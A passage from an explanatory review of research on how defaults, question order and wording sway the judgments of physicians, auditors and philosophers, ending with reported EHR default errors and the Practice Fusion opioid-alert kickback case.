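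Hiding the low-value options had a clearer effect. GPs chose a low-value option in 43.9% of cases when those options were visible and 30.5% when they were hidden, a drop of 13.4 percentage points. Soon and colleagues report that GPs in the hidden group were "44% less likely" to choose a low-value option, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The share of cases fell by 31%. They call the hidden list a default, but nothing was preselected, so it is closer to the Penn Medicine search list that put brand-name drugs behind a tab than to a prefilled quantity box.

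Many of the GPs who did not choose the low-value options had seen them, since the paper reports that 71.6% clicked to open the full list. After choosing, all the GPs saw every option and rated how likely they would be to recommend each one. Those who had used the hidden list rated low-value care only slightly lower, and the difference could be due to chance. The layout may have changed what the GPs picked more than what they thought of the options.

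Two-thirds of these GPs had practised for more than 20 years and all had practised for at least five, so the layout affected even experienced doctors. The researchers also gave them a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Hiding the options reduced low-value choices by 19 points among GPs with low scores and by 11 points among those with high scores. Only 17 of the low scorers saw the version with hidden options, so this difference is only weak evidence that reflective people are less affected by the layout.

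### Survival and mortality

A simple way to test wording is to replace a survival rate with the matching death rate. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but some patients would die from the operation.

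All three groups found surgery considerably more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying. Statistics.com's *Puzzle* reports that 84% chose surgery after reading about a one-month survival rate of 90%, and 50% after reading about 10% mortality. It describes the respondents as surgeons, whereas McNeil and colleagues describe them as physicians, so these percentages should be read with some caution.

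The physicians were choosing for themselves, in the role of a patient. Fear of an early death might affect that choice more than it would affect their advice to someone else. The experiment shows that medical training does not remove the effect of the wording, but it is less direct evidence about how physicians treat their patients.

Perneger and Agoritsas put physicians in a more professional role. They surveyed doctors in Geneva and recently discharged hospital patients about an imaginary trial of a new drug, as reported in I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011). The survey covered 1,431 doctors, with a response rate of 56%, and 1,121 patients, with a response rate of 65%. Each person read one of four descriptions of the results:

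- survival of 96% with the new drug and 94% with the old one
- mortality of 4% with the new drug and 6% with the old one
- a reduction in mortality by a third
- all of these figures together

The wording affected doctors and patients to a similar degree, which surprised the researchers. Each group had more than 1,000 people, so this comparison is better evidence about expertise than most experiments on written cases. Doctors read about drug trials as part of their work, so if professional practice protected them from framing, it should have done so here.

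Doctors who respond differently to these descriptions are not always making a mistake, however. The survival and mortality figures are equivalent, but the reduction by a third contains less information. It could mean a fall from 6% to 4%, which saves one patient in 50, or from 0.6% to 0.4%, which saves one in 500. A doctor who reads only the relative figure has to guess the absolute risks, and she may reasonably reach a different view from a colleague who has the full results. Giving doctors all the figures removes this guesswork and, according to I.M. Matters, led to the most accurate decisions.

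### A lung clot in medical and plain language

Physicians usually learn about a patient's problem in words a colleague has chosen, either in a referral letter or in conversation, and rarely as a pair of percentages. Popovich, Szecket and Nahill (2019), in *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy*, gave written cases to specialists and specialist trainees in emergency and internal medicine. One case could suggest a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly. Each physician read one of two versions and listed the diagnoses they would consider and the tests they would order.

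All the physicians who read the version emphasising the clot considered it, compared with half of those who read the other version. In a second case, about scarring of the lungs, most physicians considered and investigated that disease when the wording pointed towards it, but only a minority did so with the other wording. The result did not depend on the physicians' seniority or on their general tendency to be cautious, which the researchers measured with a third case.

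JournalFeed's *Framing Bias* reports an odds ratio of 79 for the clot, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 1,402.8. The ratio is this large because nobody in one group missed the clot, so that group's odds would be infinite without a correction. The reported numbers fit 39 of 39 physicians in one group and 15 of 30 in the other, with the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count. The difference of 50 percentage points describes the effect better than the odds ratio.

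Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 39 emergency physicians in Philadelphia. The version that suggested a clot opened with familiar warning signs, such as recent surgery, "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other version scattered the same findings through the text and described hemoptysis as blood-tinged sputum and tachycardia as a heart rate of 110. Because the versions differed in both order and wording, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

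A physician might also have a good reason to respond to the wording. A colleague who opens a handover with three classic signs of a clot probably suspects one, and her suspicion is useful evidence, as a well-chosen default is. This justifies considering a clot because of the emphasis more than it excuses missing one, since a specialist should suspect a clot from a heart rate of 110 and blood in the sputum, however plainly the text describes them.

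In the repeat experiment, physicians were again more likely to list the clot after reading the version that emphasised it, and those who listed it were more likely to put it first. Monick and Zhang found no clear relationship with age or years in practice, though with only 39 physicians they could easily have missed one. They could not repeat the test for lung scarring, because only 9% of their physicians mentioned that disease in either version. Emergency physicians rarely diagnose it, which suggests that emphasis has little effect when readers are already unlikely to consider a diagnosis.

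Half of the participants also had a 62-second countdown timer. Time pressure did not clearly change how many listed a clot, but the timed participants who listed one were more likely to put it first. The researchers wanted to know whether hurried physicians are more sensitive to wording, but they had too few participants to tell.

### From written cases to real emergency visits

In a written case, the researcher decides which facts the physician gets. A physician with a real patient can ask more questions, repeat the examination or talk to a colleague, and any of these might undo the effect of a misleading first description. The physician also knows that missing a clot could kill the patient. But real emergency departments are noisy and rushed, and important facts may arrive late or secondhand, so presentation could matter more there than on paper. Mason and colleagues add that a few research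 groups ran many of the experiments, often with small numbers of early-career participants.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for a similar effect in the records of 104 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They studied 108,019 emergency visits from 2011 to 2018 by patients with diagnosed heart failure who were short of breath. Either heart failure or a pulmonary embolism can cause shortness of breath. Before a physician saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a short reason for the visit. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. In the others, it might say only "shortness of breath".

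The researchers adjusted for age, heart rate, previous clots, recent cancer, the severity of heart failure and other patient differences. They also compared visits to the same physician, so a few physicians who rarely test for clots could not have produced the result.

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
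| Blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, physicians tested for a clot about a third less often and looked for heart failure more often. We would expect this if the note influenced physicians in the same way as the wording of a written case. But nobody assigned the notes at random. The patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots, and the nurse may have seen signs that nobody recorded. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart failure was getting worse, so the physician may have been responding to the patient and not to the note.

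The 30-day results help show whether physicians were biased by the note or used it sensibly. If the note had correctly identified patients with a lower risk of a clot, fewer of them should have turned out to have one, but the rates were almost equal. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 points higher. That is compatible with a somewhat lower risk, but not with a risk one third lower, which would have matched the fall in testing. This check is less exact because some clots may have formed after the visit.

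Ly and colleagues conclude that the note probably delayed some diagnoses, though the number of patients involved was small. The note mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits, and physicians found a clot in the emergency department in only about two of them (an unadjusted rate of 0.05%). At the rate for the other visits, they would have found about 11. Physicians missed most clots at the first visit whether or not the note mentioned heart failure, and Ly and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring explains only a small part of the delay. They also do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

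Whether this is anchoring is debatable. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that in the original experiments even a random number could shift people's estimates. A triage note, by contrast, is relevant information from a colleague. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to critics, Ly and Song accept that earlier research on anchoring used numbers and that controlled experiments on anchoring to a diagnosis would be useful. The study compared notes that mentioned heart failure with notes that did not, rather than early mentions with late ones, so it supports the experiments on emphasis more than those on order.

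A hospital could run the missing experiment by randomly showing physicians either the nurse's diagnosis or only the symptoms. Ly and colleagues suggest showing symptoms instead of diagnoses to reduce anchoring. That might speed up the diagnosis of some clots, but about 99 in 100 of these patients had no clot diagnosed within 30 days. Heart failure may well have been the right explanation for many of them, and removing that diagnosis from the note could delay their treatment.

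## Auditors and philosophers: does more expertise protect?

Most of the experiments with physicians were too small to show whether seniority protects against the effects of order and wording. Studies of auditors and philosophers provide further tests. Auditors collect evidence over weeks, revise their opinions as it arrives, and must be sceptical under their professional standards. Philosophers learn to notice when two of their judgments conflict, so they should quickly see that the order of two questions is irrelevant to the answers.

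### Conflicting evidence in an audit

In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), Tubbs, Messier and Knechel tested the belief-adjustment model in four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. The model predicts that order matters only when the evidence conflicts. All the evidence was positive in the first experiment and negative in the second, and its order made no clear difference in either. The other two experiments used two or four pieces of mixed evidence. Some auditors gave a new judgment after each piece, and others gave a single judgment at the end.

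In the third experiment, the most recent evidence had more influence only on auditors who judged step by step, while in the fourth it had more influence on both groups. This would make sense if the fourth experiment was the one with four pieces of evidence, because people can weigh two findings together but may have to consider four of them one at a time.

Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that experience reduced this recency effect. They also studied the main safeguard in an audit firm, review by a more senior auditor. The reviewers received a judgment that already contained a recency effect. The researchers expected experience to influence how much of the effect remained after the review, but found only weak support for this. One possible reason is that reviewers who start from a subordinate's conclusion stay close to it, much as medical residents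 accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses researchers suggested to them.

Other researchers found no benefit from experience. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, asked 57 auditors whether a company's internal controls would prevent serious errors in its accounts. The auditors read two positive and two negative pieces of evidence in one of two orders. The recency effect was no smaller among experienced auditors. But if the auditors were evenly divided by order and experience, each group had only about 14 people, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

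### Managers and partners move the threshold

Brown (2009), in *Order Effects And The Audit Materiality Revision Choice*, reports that the most senior auditors showed the largest order effects. His experiment concerned materiality, the threshold above which an error in the accounts matters to people who rely on them. A common rule of thumb sets it at 5% to 10% of operating income. An auditor who raises the threshold after finding errors can reclassify a material error as immaterial. At Enron, Waste Management and Sunbeam, the auditors identified improper accounting, let it continue and later argued that the amounts were immaterial.

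Brown gave 83 auditors at a regional US firm a case in which the errors exceeded the threshold by 2%. The auditors estimated how likely they were to raise the threshold enough to cover the errors. Then they read two sets of facts that favoured raising it and two that did not, giving a new estimate after each set. One group read the favourable facts first, and the other read them last.

The table shows how many more percentage points the estimates rose when the favourable facts came last. It leaves out 16 auditors who rated the client's risk as medium.

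| | Low-risk client | High-risk client |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and new seniors (average 2.3 years' experience) | 7 (14 people) | 32 (12 people) |
| Experienced seniors and supervisors (8.2 years) | 11 (8 people) | 37 (7 people) |
| Managers and partners (18.6 years) | 33 (12 people) | 31 (14 people) |

With the high-risk client, order influenced all three groups about equally, though managers and partners slightly less. They were more influenced than the others only with the low-risk client, and that result is based on 12 people. Brown also excluded four auditors whose estimates moved against the evidence, which probably made the order effects look larger. His results are reasonable evidence that seniority did not protect these auditors, but weak evidence that it made them more susceptible to order.

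The step-by-step method may have put senior auditors at a disadvantage. Krull and colleagues also found more recency among experienced auditors and suggested that they are less used to judging evidence one piece at a time. Brown argues, however, that the format is realistic, because managers and partners receive periodic summaries from their staff during an audit.

Brown had expected the early facts to have more influence when the client was low-risk, because Anderson and Maletta had found such a primacy effect in 1999. The auditors in that study assessed a company's sales and the money its customers owed. When the risk was low and the negative evidence came first, they gave too little weight to the later positive evidence. When the risk was high, the primacy effect disappeared. The usual explanation is that people make less effort when little seems to be at stake, so their attention fades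 before they reach the later evidence. Brown's auditors may have kept paying attention because they had to answer a question after every set of facts.

### Accountability, documentation and seeing everything at once

If order effects depend on effort, firms can try to reduce them by giving auditors a reason to work harder. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) reviews research that supports this view. In an experiment by Kennedy (1993), auditors and business students judged whether a company would stay in business, answering once after seeing all the evidence. The students showed a recency effect, but the auditors, who were familiar with the task, did not. Telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced the effect, presumably among the students, since the auditors had shown none.

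Cushing and Ahlawat (1996) found that recency effects also declined when auditors had to document their work. Brown reports that group decisions and having auditors go back over their own judgments have also worked in experiments. All of these remedies make people reconsider the evidence as a whole. A reviewer who mainly reads a subordinate's conclusion may not do so, which could explain why review helped less.

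Pietsch and Messier suggest that moderate time pressure might reduce recency by making auditors concentrate, while severe pressure might increase it. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, although most audits have a deadline.

Letting auditors see all the evidence before they answer does not always prevent order effects. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, tested this with 253 experienced auditors from a large firm in Germany. In a case based on a real audit, the auditors estimated the probability that a struggling steel company would survive the next 12 months. In the first experiment, 161 auditors revised their estimates after each of four pieces of evidence. In the second, the other 92 received eight pieces and answered once at the end. The table shows the average change in the estimate.

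| | Positive evidence last | Negative evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer after each of four pieces | +8.4 points | −4.0 points | 12.4 points |
| One answer after all eight pieces | +0.8 points | −10.9 points | 11.7 points |

The recency effect was almost as large when the auditors answered only once, whereas Kennedy's auditors had shown none in that format. Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of reading. Both studies used eight pieces of evidence, but Kennedy's averaged 13 words and came with no background, while Koch and colleagues' averaged about 73 words and came with a long description of the company. Auditors who can't hold all the evidence in mind may judge it piece by piece even when nobody asks them to. A real audit file contains far more than eight paragraphs, so Kennedy's finding of no recency effect may not apply to it.

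Auditors' years of work made no clear difference to the order effect in either experiment, but their experience with the industry did in the first. The auditors rated their experience with steel companies from 1 to 7, and each extra point reduced the order effect by about four percentage points. At that rate, an auditor three points above the average would show almost no order effect. However, this result may be due to chance, because the researchers checked several background characteristics, and industry experience did not clearly help in the second experiment.

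Koch and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure scepticism, including habits such as questioning evidence and postponing judgment. In the first experiment, the order effect was 7.6 points among auditors who scored high and 16.5 points among those who scored low, but the main statistical test did not rule out chance as the explanation (p = 0.087). Partners scored about the same as junior auditors, so if scepticism does protect auditors, a long career does not seem to increase it.

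### The trolley problem in two orders

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested philosophers on cases that most of them already knew. The best-known pair comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless somebody acts. In the version the researchers call Push, a bystander can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Switch, she can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead.

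Professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities rated each action in turn on a seven-point moral scale. Many people think pushing is worse than diverting, while others see both as killing one person to save five. Either view is defensible, but a philosopher's choice between them should not depend on which case she reads first. The table shows the share of participants who gave both actions the same rating.

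| | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a focus on ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. The order effect arises because opinions about Switch are less stable than opinions about Push. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker tend to judge Switch more harshly, but people who have just approved of Switch don't become much more willing to push. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) found a similar pattern and argue that order affects judgments of an action only when people normally accept that action and it immediately follows one they reject.

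Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in two other kinds of scenario. One kind paired cases in which people behaved identically but the consequences differed, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. The other paired a harmful act with a failure to help, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and not offering her one's own.

The researchers then asked about the general principles behind these judgments, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. People often cite the doctrine to justify treating the two trolley cases differently, since the hiker's body stops the vehicle in Push, while the person on the side track in Switch plays no part in saving the five. Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% accepted the doctrine,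 compared with 46% of those who had read Push first.

The order of the cases thus seems to have affected the philosophers' principles as well as their ratings. Philosophers who had rated the two actions differently may have looked for a principle that justified the difference and found one they knew well. But the evidence was mixed. The order did not clearly change their views on whether harmful acts are worse than failures to help, and it changed their views on double effect partly through scenarios unrelated to that doctrine.

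### Time to reflect

The philosophers may have answered too fast, since their median time on the first scenario was 40 seconds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore ran a second experiment, described in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

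The researchers told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection also made them less likely to give the two trolley cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54% among the others), but it did not clearly reduce the effect of order.

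On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a move from slightly good to slightly bad. The share who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Among participants who read a version in which the bystander uses a lever to drop the person through a trapdoor instead of pushing him, the shares were 46% and 70%.

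The second experiment also tested framing, using a well-known problem from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Half of the participants read the same options described as deaths, so that 600 people would die under the first programme. Every participant also read an equivalent problem about a nuclear accident, worded the opposite way from their disease problem. The order of the two problems was random.

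Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first such problem they read described deaths, compared with 32% when it described lives saved. The wording shifted their choices by 47 percentage points and those of the other academics by 40 points (83% versus 43%). The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the philosophers were less affected by the wording.

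For the trolley cases, the evidence that philosophers were equally affected is weaker than the paper suggests. The order effect was about 14 percentage points for ethics specialists and other philosophers combined. It was about 22 points for all participants, which implies about 27 points for non-philosophers. The gap between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but philosophy may have provided some protection that the experiment was too small to confirm. In the 2012 figures, the order effect was slightly larger for philosophers.

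Specialised knowledge did not clearly reduce order effects either. In the second experiment, 77% of philosophers said they knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they already had a stable opinion, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed clearly smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, it was 42% and 52%. There were only 99 specialists, and the researchers compared many subgroups, so this is not good evidence that specialists do worse.

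The effect on the philosophers' principles did not reappear in the second experiment. Among those who read Switch first, 59% supported the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who read it second. The confidence interval rules out an effect as large as the 16 points in the first experiment. However, the second experiment included different scenarios and asked half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper replication.

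### The expertise defence

Moral philosophers often use judgments about imaginary cases as evidence for or against a theory. If those judgments depend on the order of the cases, they may be poor evidence. The usual reply is the expertise defence. As Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, it often compares philosophy with mathematics or physics. Untrained people's mistakes about physics do not cast doubt on physicists' judgments, so their mistakes about trolley cases should not cast doubt on philosophers' judgments.

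This defence was a fair objection when it first appeared, because researchers had tested almost only laypeople. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results made it harder to maintain. Its supporters can still argue that the experiments tested the wrong kind of expertise, or that the changes in judgment were reasonable.

Rini makes the first argument in a separate critique of the 2012 experiment. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should be able to remember her opinion of it instead of forming a new one, and the order of the questions should not change what she remembers. Since order did affect the answers, Rini suspects that many participants either had never settled on a view or knew that their views varied. This need not damage philosophy, as long as those participants are not the people who base theories on their reactions to such cases.

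The second experiment was partly a response to this argument. If Rini is right, philosophers who reported a stable opinion should have resisted the effect of order, but they did not clearly do so. Rini replies that people may claim stable opinions because professionals find it embarrassing to admit to unstable ones. She would prefer to test philosophers who rely on particular judgments in their published work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that order would sway the most prominent writers on the trolley problem, but they have found no evidence that the effect disappears at any level of expertise.

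Horne and Livengood make the second argument, that a change of rating may not be a bias. Participants rated the first case before they saw the second, so they may have learned something between the two ratings. For example, a philosopher who condemns pushing the hiker and then reads about the switch may notice that both actions kill one person to save five, and rate the second more harshly to be consistent. A philosopher who sees the cases in the other order might notice the same thing, but only after rating Switch. If she could go back and change that rating, the order effect might shrink or disappear.

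Schwitzgebel answers that experts are unlikely to learn much about such familiar cases from a short questionnaire. He also points out that participants judged the doctrine of double effect after seeing all the cases, so a difference in those judgments cannot come from having seen only some of them. The second reply is good, but it relies on the one main result that did not reappear in 2015.

The framing results are a better answer. Philosophers' choices differed by 47 points depending on the wording of the first disaster problem they read, before they had answered another one they might want to be consistent with. Mandel has suggested that these choices could also be reasonable, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. The certain option then sounds better when described in lives saved and worse when described in deaths. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that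 participants responded differently to the same wording when it came second, which this explanation does not predict. Philosophers who knew the problem should also have understood that the numbers were exact.

Horne and Livengood add that people's perceptions also depend on order, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees that a few order effects would not discredit a method, but says their size and frequency matter. In his experiments with Cushman, order typically changed the answers of 10% to 20% of participants, so most philosophers may have been unaffected. He still considers even a 20% chance of instability worrying when an argument depends on several such judgments. If each of five judgments independently has an 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is only 33%.

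### Testing five biases

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested whether expertise protects against a wider range of influences. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with one of two framings that should not affect the answer. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. One version said that making the noise would result in the swimmers "being saved", and the other said it would result in the fisherman "being killed".

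This wording clearly affected laypeople but not philosophers. The framing of a problem like Tversky and Kahneman's affected both groups. It had the largest effect in the study and the only statistically significant one among the philosophers. Neither group's answers clearly depended on whether the scenario described the participant's own action or someone else's, although earlier experiments had suggested that this mattered to philosophers. Results were less certain for both groups in the other two scenarios, which tested how people mentally group gains and losses and whether an irrelevant extra option influences them.

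Across all five scenarios, framing affected philosophers somewhat less than laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also did not establish that this difference varied between scenarios. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if it is almost the same size in both. The result from the shark scenario is therefore a promising sign that expertise protects against some kinds of framing, but it needs to be replicated.

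Horvath and Wiegmann think the expertise defence might survive in a limited form, as a list of influences that philosophers have been shown to resist. Philosophers could not work out that list by reflection alone, because the disease problem is not obviously harder than the shark problem. If anything, the disease problem should have been easier, since it is much better known.

### Where experience helped

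Experience with a particular kind of case has protected experts more reliably than general seniority. Auditors who knew the steel industry were less affected by presentation order, and Kennedy's auditors did better than business students on a task from the auditors' own work. This fits the claim by Al Essa and colleagues that knowing how similar diseases differ protects physicians from misleading details. However, none of these researchers randomly assigned people to gain experience, so the experienced participants may have differed in other ways.

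Experience with the task also did not prevent order effects when auditors had a lot of information to process. Brown's managers and partners had made materiality decisions for an average of 11 years, and the order of the facts still changed their answers. Brown, as well as Pietsch and Messier, cites experiments by Arnold and colleagues in which experienced auditors with a lot to process showed as much recency as others, or more, even if they knew the task well.

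The amount of information can't explain the philosophers' results, because the cases were only a few sentences long and most of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem. Philosophers also tend to be careful thinkers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which they did unusually well on short maths problems that have a tempting wrong answer. But people can check their answers to such problems. Nobody can look up whether it is right to push the hiker, so philosophers may have thought about the case many times without ever finding out that they were wrong.

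The same may be true of materiality, which professional standards leave largely to the auditor's judgment. When auditors predict whether a company will survive the next 12 months, they eventually learn the answer. Experience may therefore help most when people get clear feedback and the evidence is limited enough to consider all at once. No experiment described here varied the feedback, so this is a guess. If it is right, years of prescribing opioids may do little to reduce the default quantity's influence on physicians, because they seldom find out how many tablets their patients took.

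## Reports of harm: default errors and prescribing alerts paid for by drug companies

In the trials of lower opioid defaults, researchers chose numbers they expected to be safe and then checked what happened. Hospitals set many other defaults for administrative convenience, and some cause errors because they do not suit a particular patient or are out of date. In at least one case, a software company let a drug maker help design its prompts to physicians.

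### Errors that began with a default

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), an independent state agency, analysed 324 reports of errors linked to default values in EHRs. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts started with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, picked out the 487 that contained the word "default" and kept those they judged relevant.

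The most common problems were a wrong time (200 reports), a wrong dose (71) and misuse of a function that automatically stops an order (28), according to Health Data Management's *Study Links Medical Errors to EHR Default Values*. Wrong times were the most common partly because hospitals often build default times into drug and laboratory orders to coordinate their staff's work, as Healthcare Innovation's *Study Finds EHR Errors Related to Default Values Could Affect Patient Safety* (2013) explains.

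Suppose a hospital gives a certain antibiotic at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., and a physician orders it at 10 a.m. for a patient with a serious infection. Unless the physician changes the start time, the patient may wait 11 hours for the first dose. If the software also ends antibiotic orders after seven days and this patient needs ten, the patient will miss the last three days of treatment unless somebody renews the order.

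The analysts could identify the source of the wrong value in 168 reports. In 128 of these, someone had failed to change a default. In 19, the software had overwritten a value the user had entered. Other users had left part of an order blank, and the software had filled it in. A blank field therefore makes users choose only if the software requires an entry. Nine reports concerned defaults that no longer matched current practice.

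Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients* says that 97% of the 324 reported errors caused no harm, while four caused harm, including two that required hospitalisation.

These figures cannot measure how often defaults cause errors. A report exists only if somebody noticed the mistake and wrote it up, and nobody counted the orders clinicians placed with a default over those nearly nine years. The search would also have missed any report that described the problem without using the word "default".

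The mix of reported errors may be misleading too. A nurse can see that a dose is due at the wrong hour, but a prescription for 20 tablets looks normal even if the patient needs only 10. Safety reports would rarely include the excess prescribing measured in the opioid trials or unnecessary pre-ticked orders, like the telemetry orders studied by Rubins and colleagues. Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* quotes a warning against order sets with every medication already ticked.

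### A pain alert paid for by an opioid maker

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave its EHR to medical practices for free and earned money partly by selling alerts to drug companies. The alerts, a type of feature called clinical decision support, suggested that the clinician consider a test, assessment or treatment when a patient's record met certain conditions.

In January 2020 the company admitted that a drugmaker had paid it for an alert intended to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which enter the bloodstream gradually and relieve pain for longer. The label on the drugmaker's leading product told physicians to reserve it for patients whose pain other treatments could not adequately control. Court documents call the drugmaker "Pharma Co. X". Reuters, citing unnamed sources, identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with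 drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Purdue declined to confirm its involvement to NPR (Mann, 2020).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, traces the deal to 2013. At first the two companies discussed using the EHR to screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but did not pursue this. By 2015 the client was worried that physicians were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion estimated that an alert about pain would bring the client 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

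In March 2016 the client agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 was for an analysis of past records. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage use of the client's products.

### How the alert worked on screen

The alert ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and had three parts.

1. A first message encouraged the clinician to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
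2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second message suggested a questionnaire about the severity and impact of the pain.
3. A third message called for a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

The clinician filled in the plan from a drop-down menu. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the document that sets out the criminal charges, reproduces the menu. The menu had ten options in alphabetical order, including biofeedback, non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy and surgery. Opioid therapy was seventh, and short-acting and extended-release drugs shared that line.

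Neither document mentions a preselected option, and opioids were not at the top or bottom of the list. Judging by the Chicago experiment on grouped menus, listing the two kinds of opioid separately would probably have drawn more attention to them. A physician who knew all the research on defaults and order effects could have found nothing wrong with this menu's layout.

The menu listed extended-release opioids on equal terms with the other treatments, even for patients whose pain was not severe or who had never taken an opioid. This conflicted with new guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain. If a patient needed an opioid, physicians were to start with an immediate-release one. Extended-release opioids were only for patients with severe, continuous pain who had already taken immediate-release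 opioids daily for at least a week.

Employees of both companies read these guidelines while designing the alert but did not incorporate the recommendations. The client's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to appear as an option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

### What the company admitted, and what it did not

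The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* announced both a criminal and a civil resolution. Practice Fusion admitted the facts behind the criminal case, but no court has decided whether the company was liable for the other civil claims, which remain allegations.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Practice Fusion sought and accepted a kickback for an alert intended to increase extended-release opioid prescriptions | Admitted |
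| The opioid maker's marketers helped to design that alert | Admitted |
| Clinicians who received the alert prescribed these drugs at a higher rate | Admitted |
| The alert caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions | In the criminal charges, but not in the admitted facts |
| Practice Fusion took kickbacks for 13 other alerts | Civil allegation |
| Practice Fusion misrepresented its software to obtain federal certification | Civil allegation |

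Practice Fusion allegedly let drug companies choose the guidelines behind its sponsored alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and, in some cases, write their text. By choosing the guidelines, a sponsor can decide which treatments look standard, and by setting the conditions, it can decide which patients the physician is prompted to reconsider.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay just over $26 million in the criminal case and about $118.6 million in the civil settlements. The civil sum also covers the certification claims, which had nothing to do with influencing prescriptions, so the $145 million total does not measure the harm done by the pain alert.

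Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies but agreed to seek dismissal if the company kept to the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement. The agreement required an independent oversight organisation to review and approve any sponsored alert before the company could use it. Practice Fusion told NPR that it had already deleted its sponsored alerts in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020), which ran for three years, also required the company to keep a current list of known bugs for its customers and maintain systems for detecting risks to patients, such as inaccurate prescriptions on the screen.

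Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had not given its oversight organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of the organisation's expenses, and had failed to replace it after it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but settled the dispute in March 2022 by paying $200,000 and accepting an eleven-week extension, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

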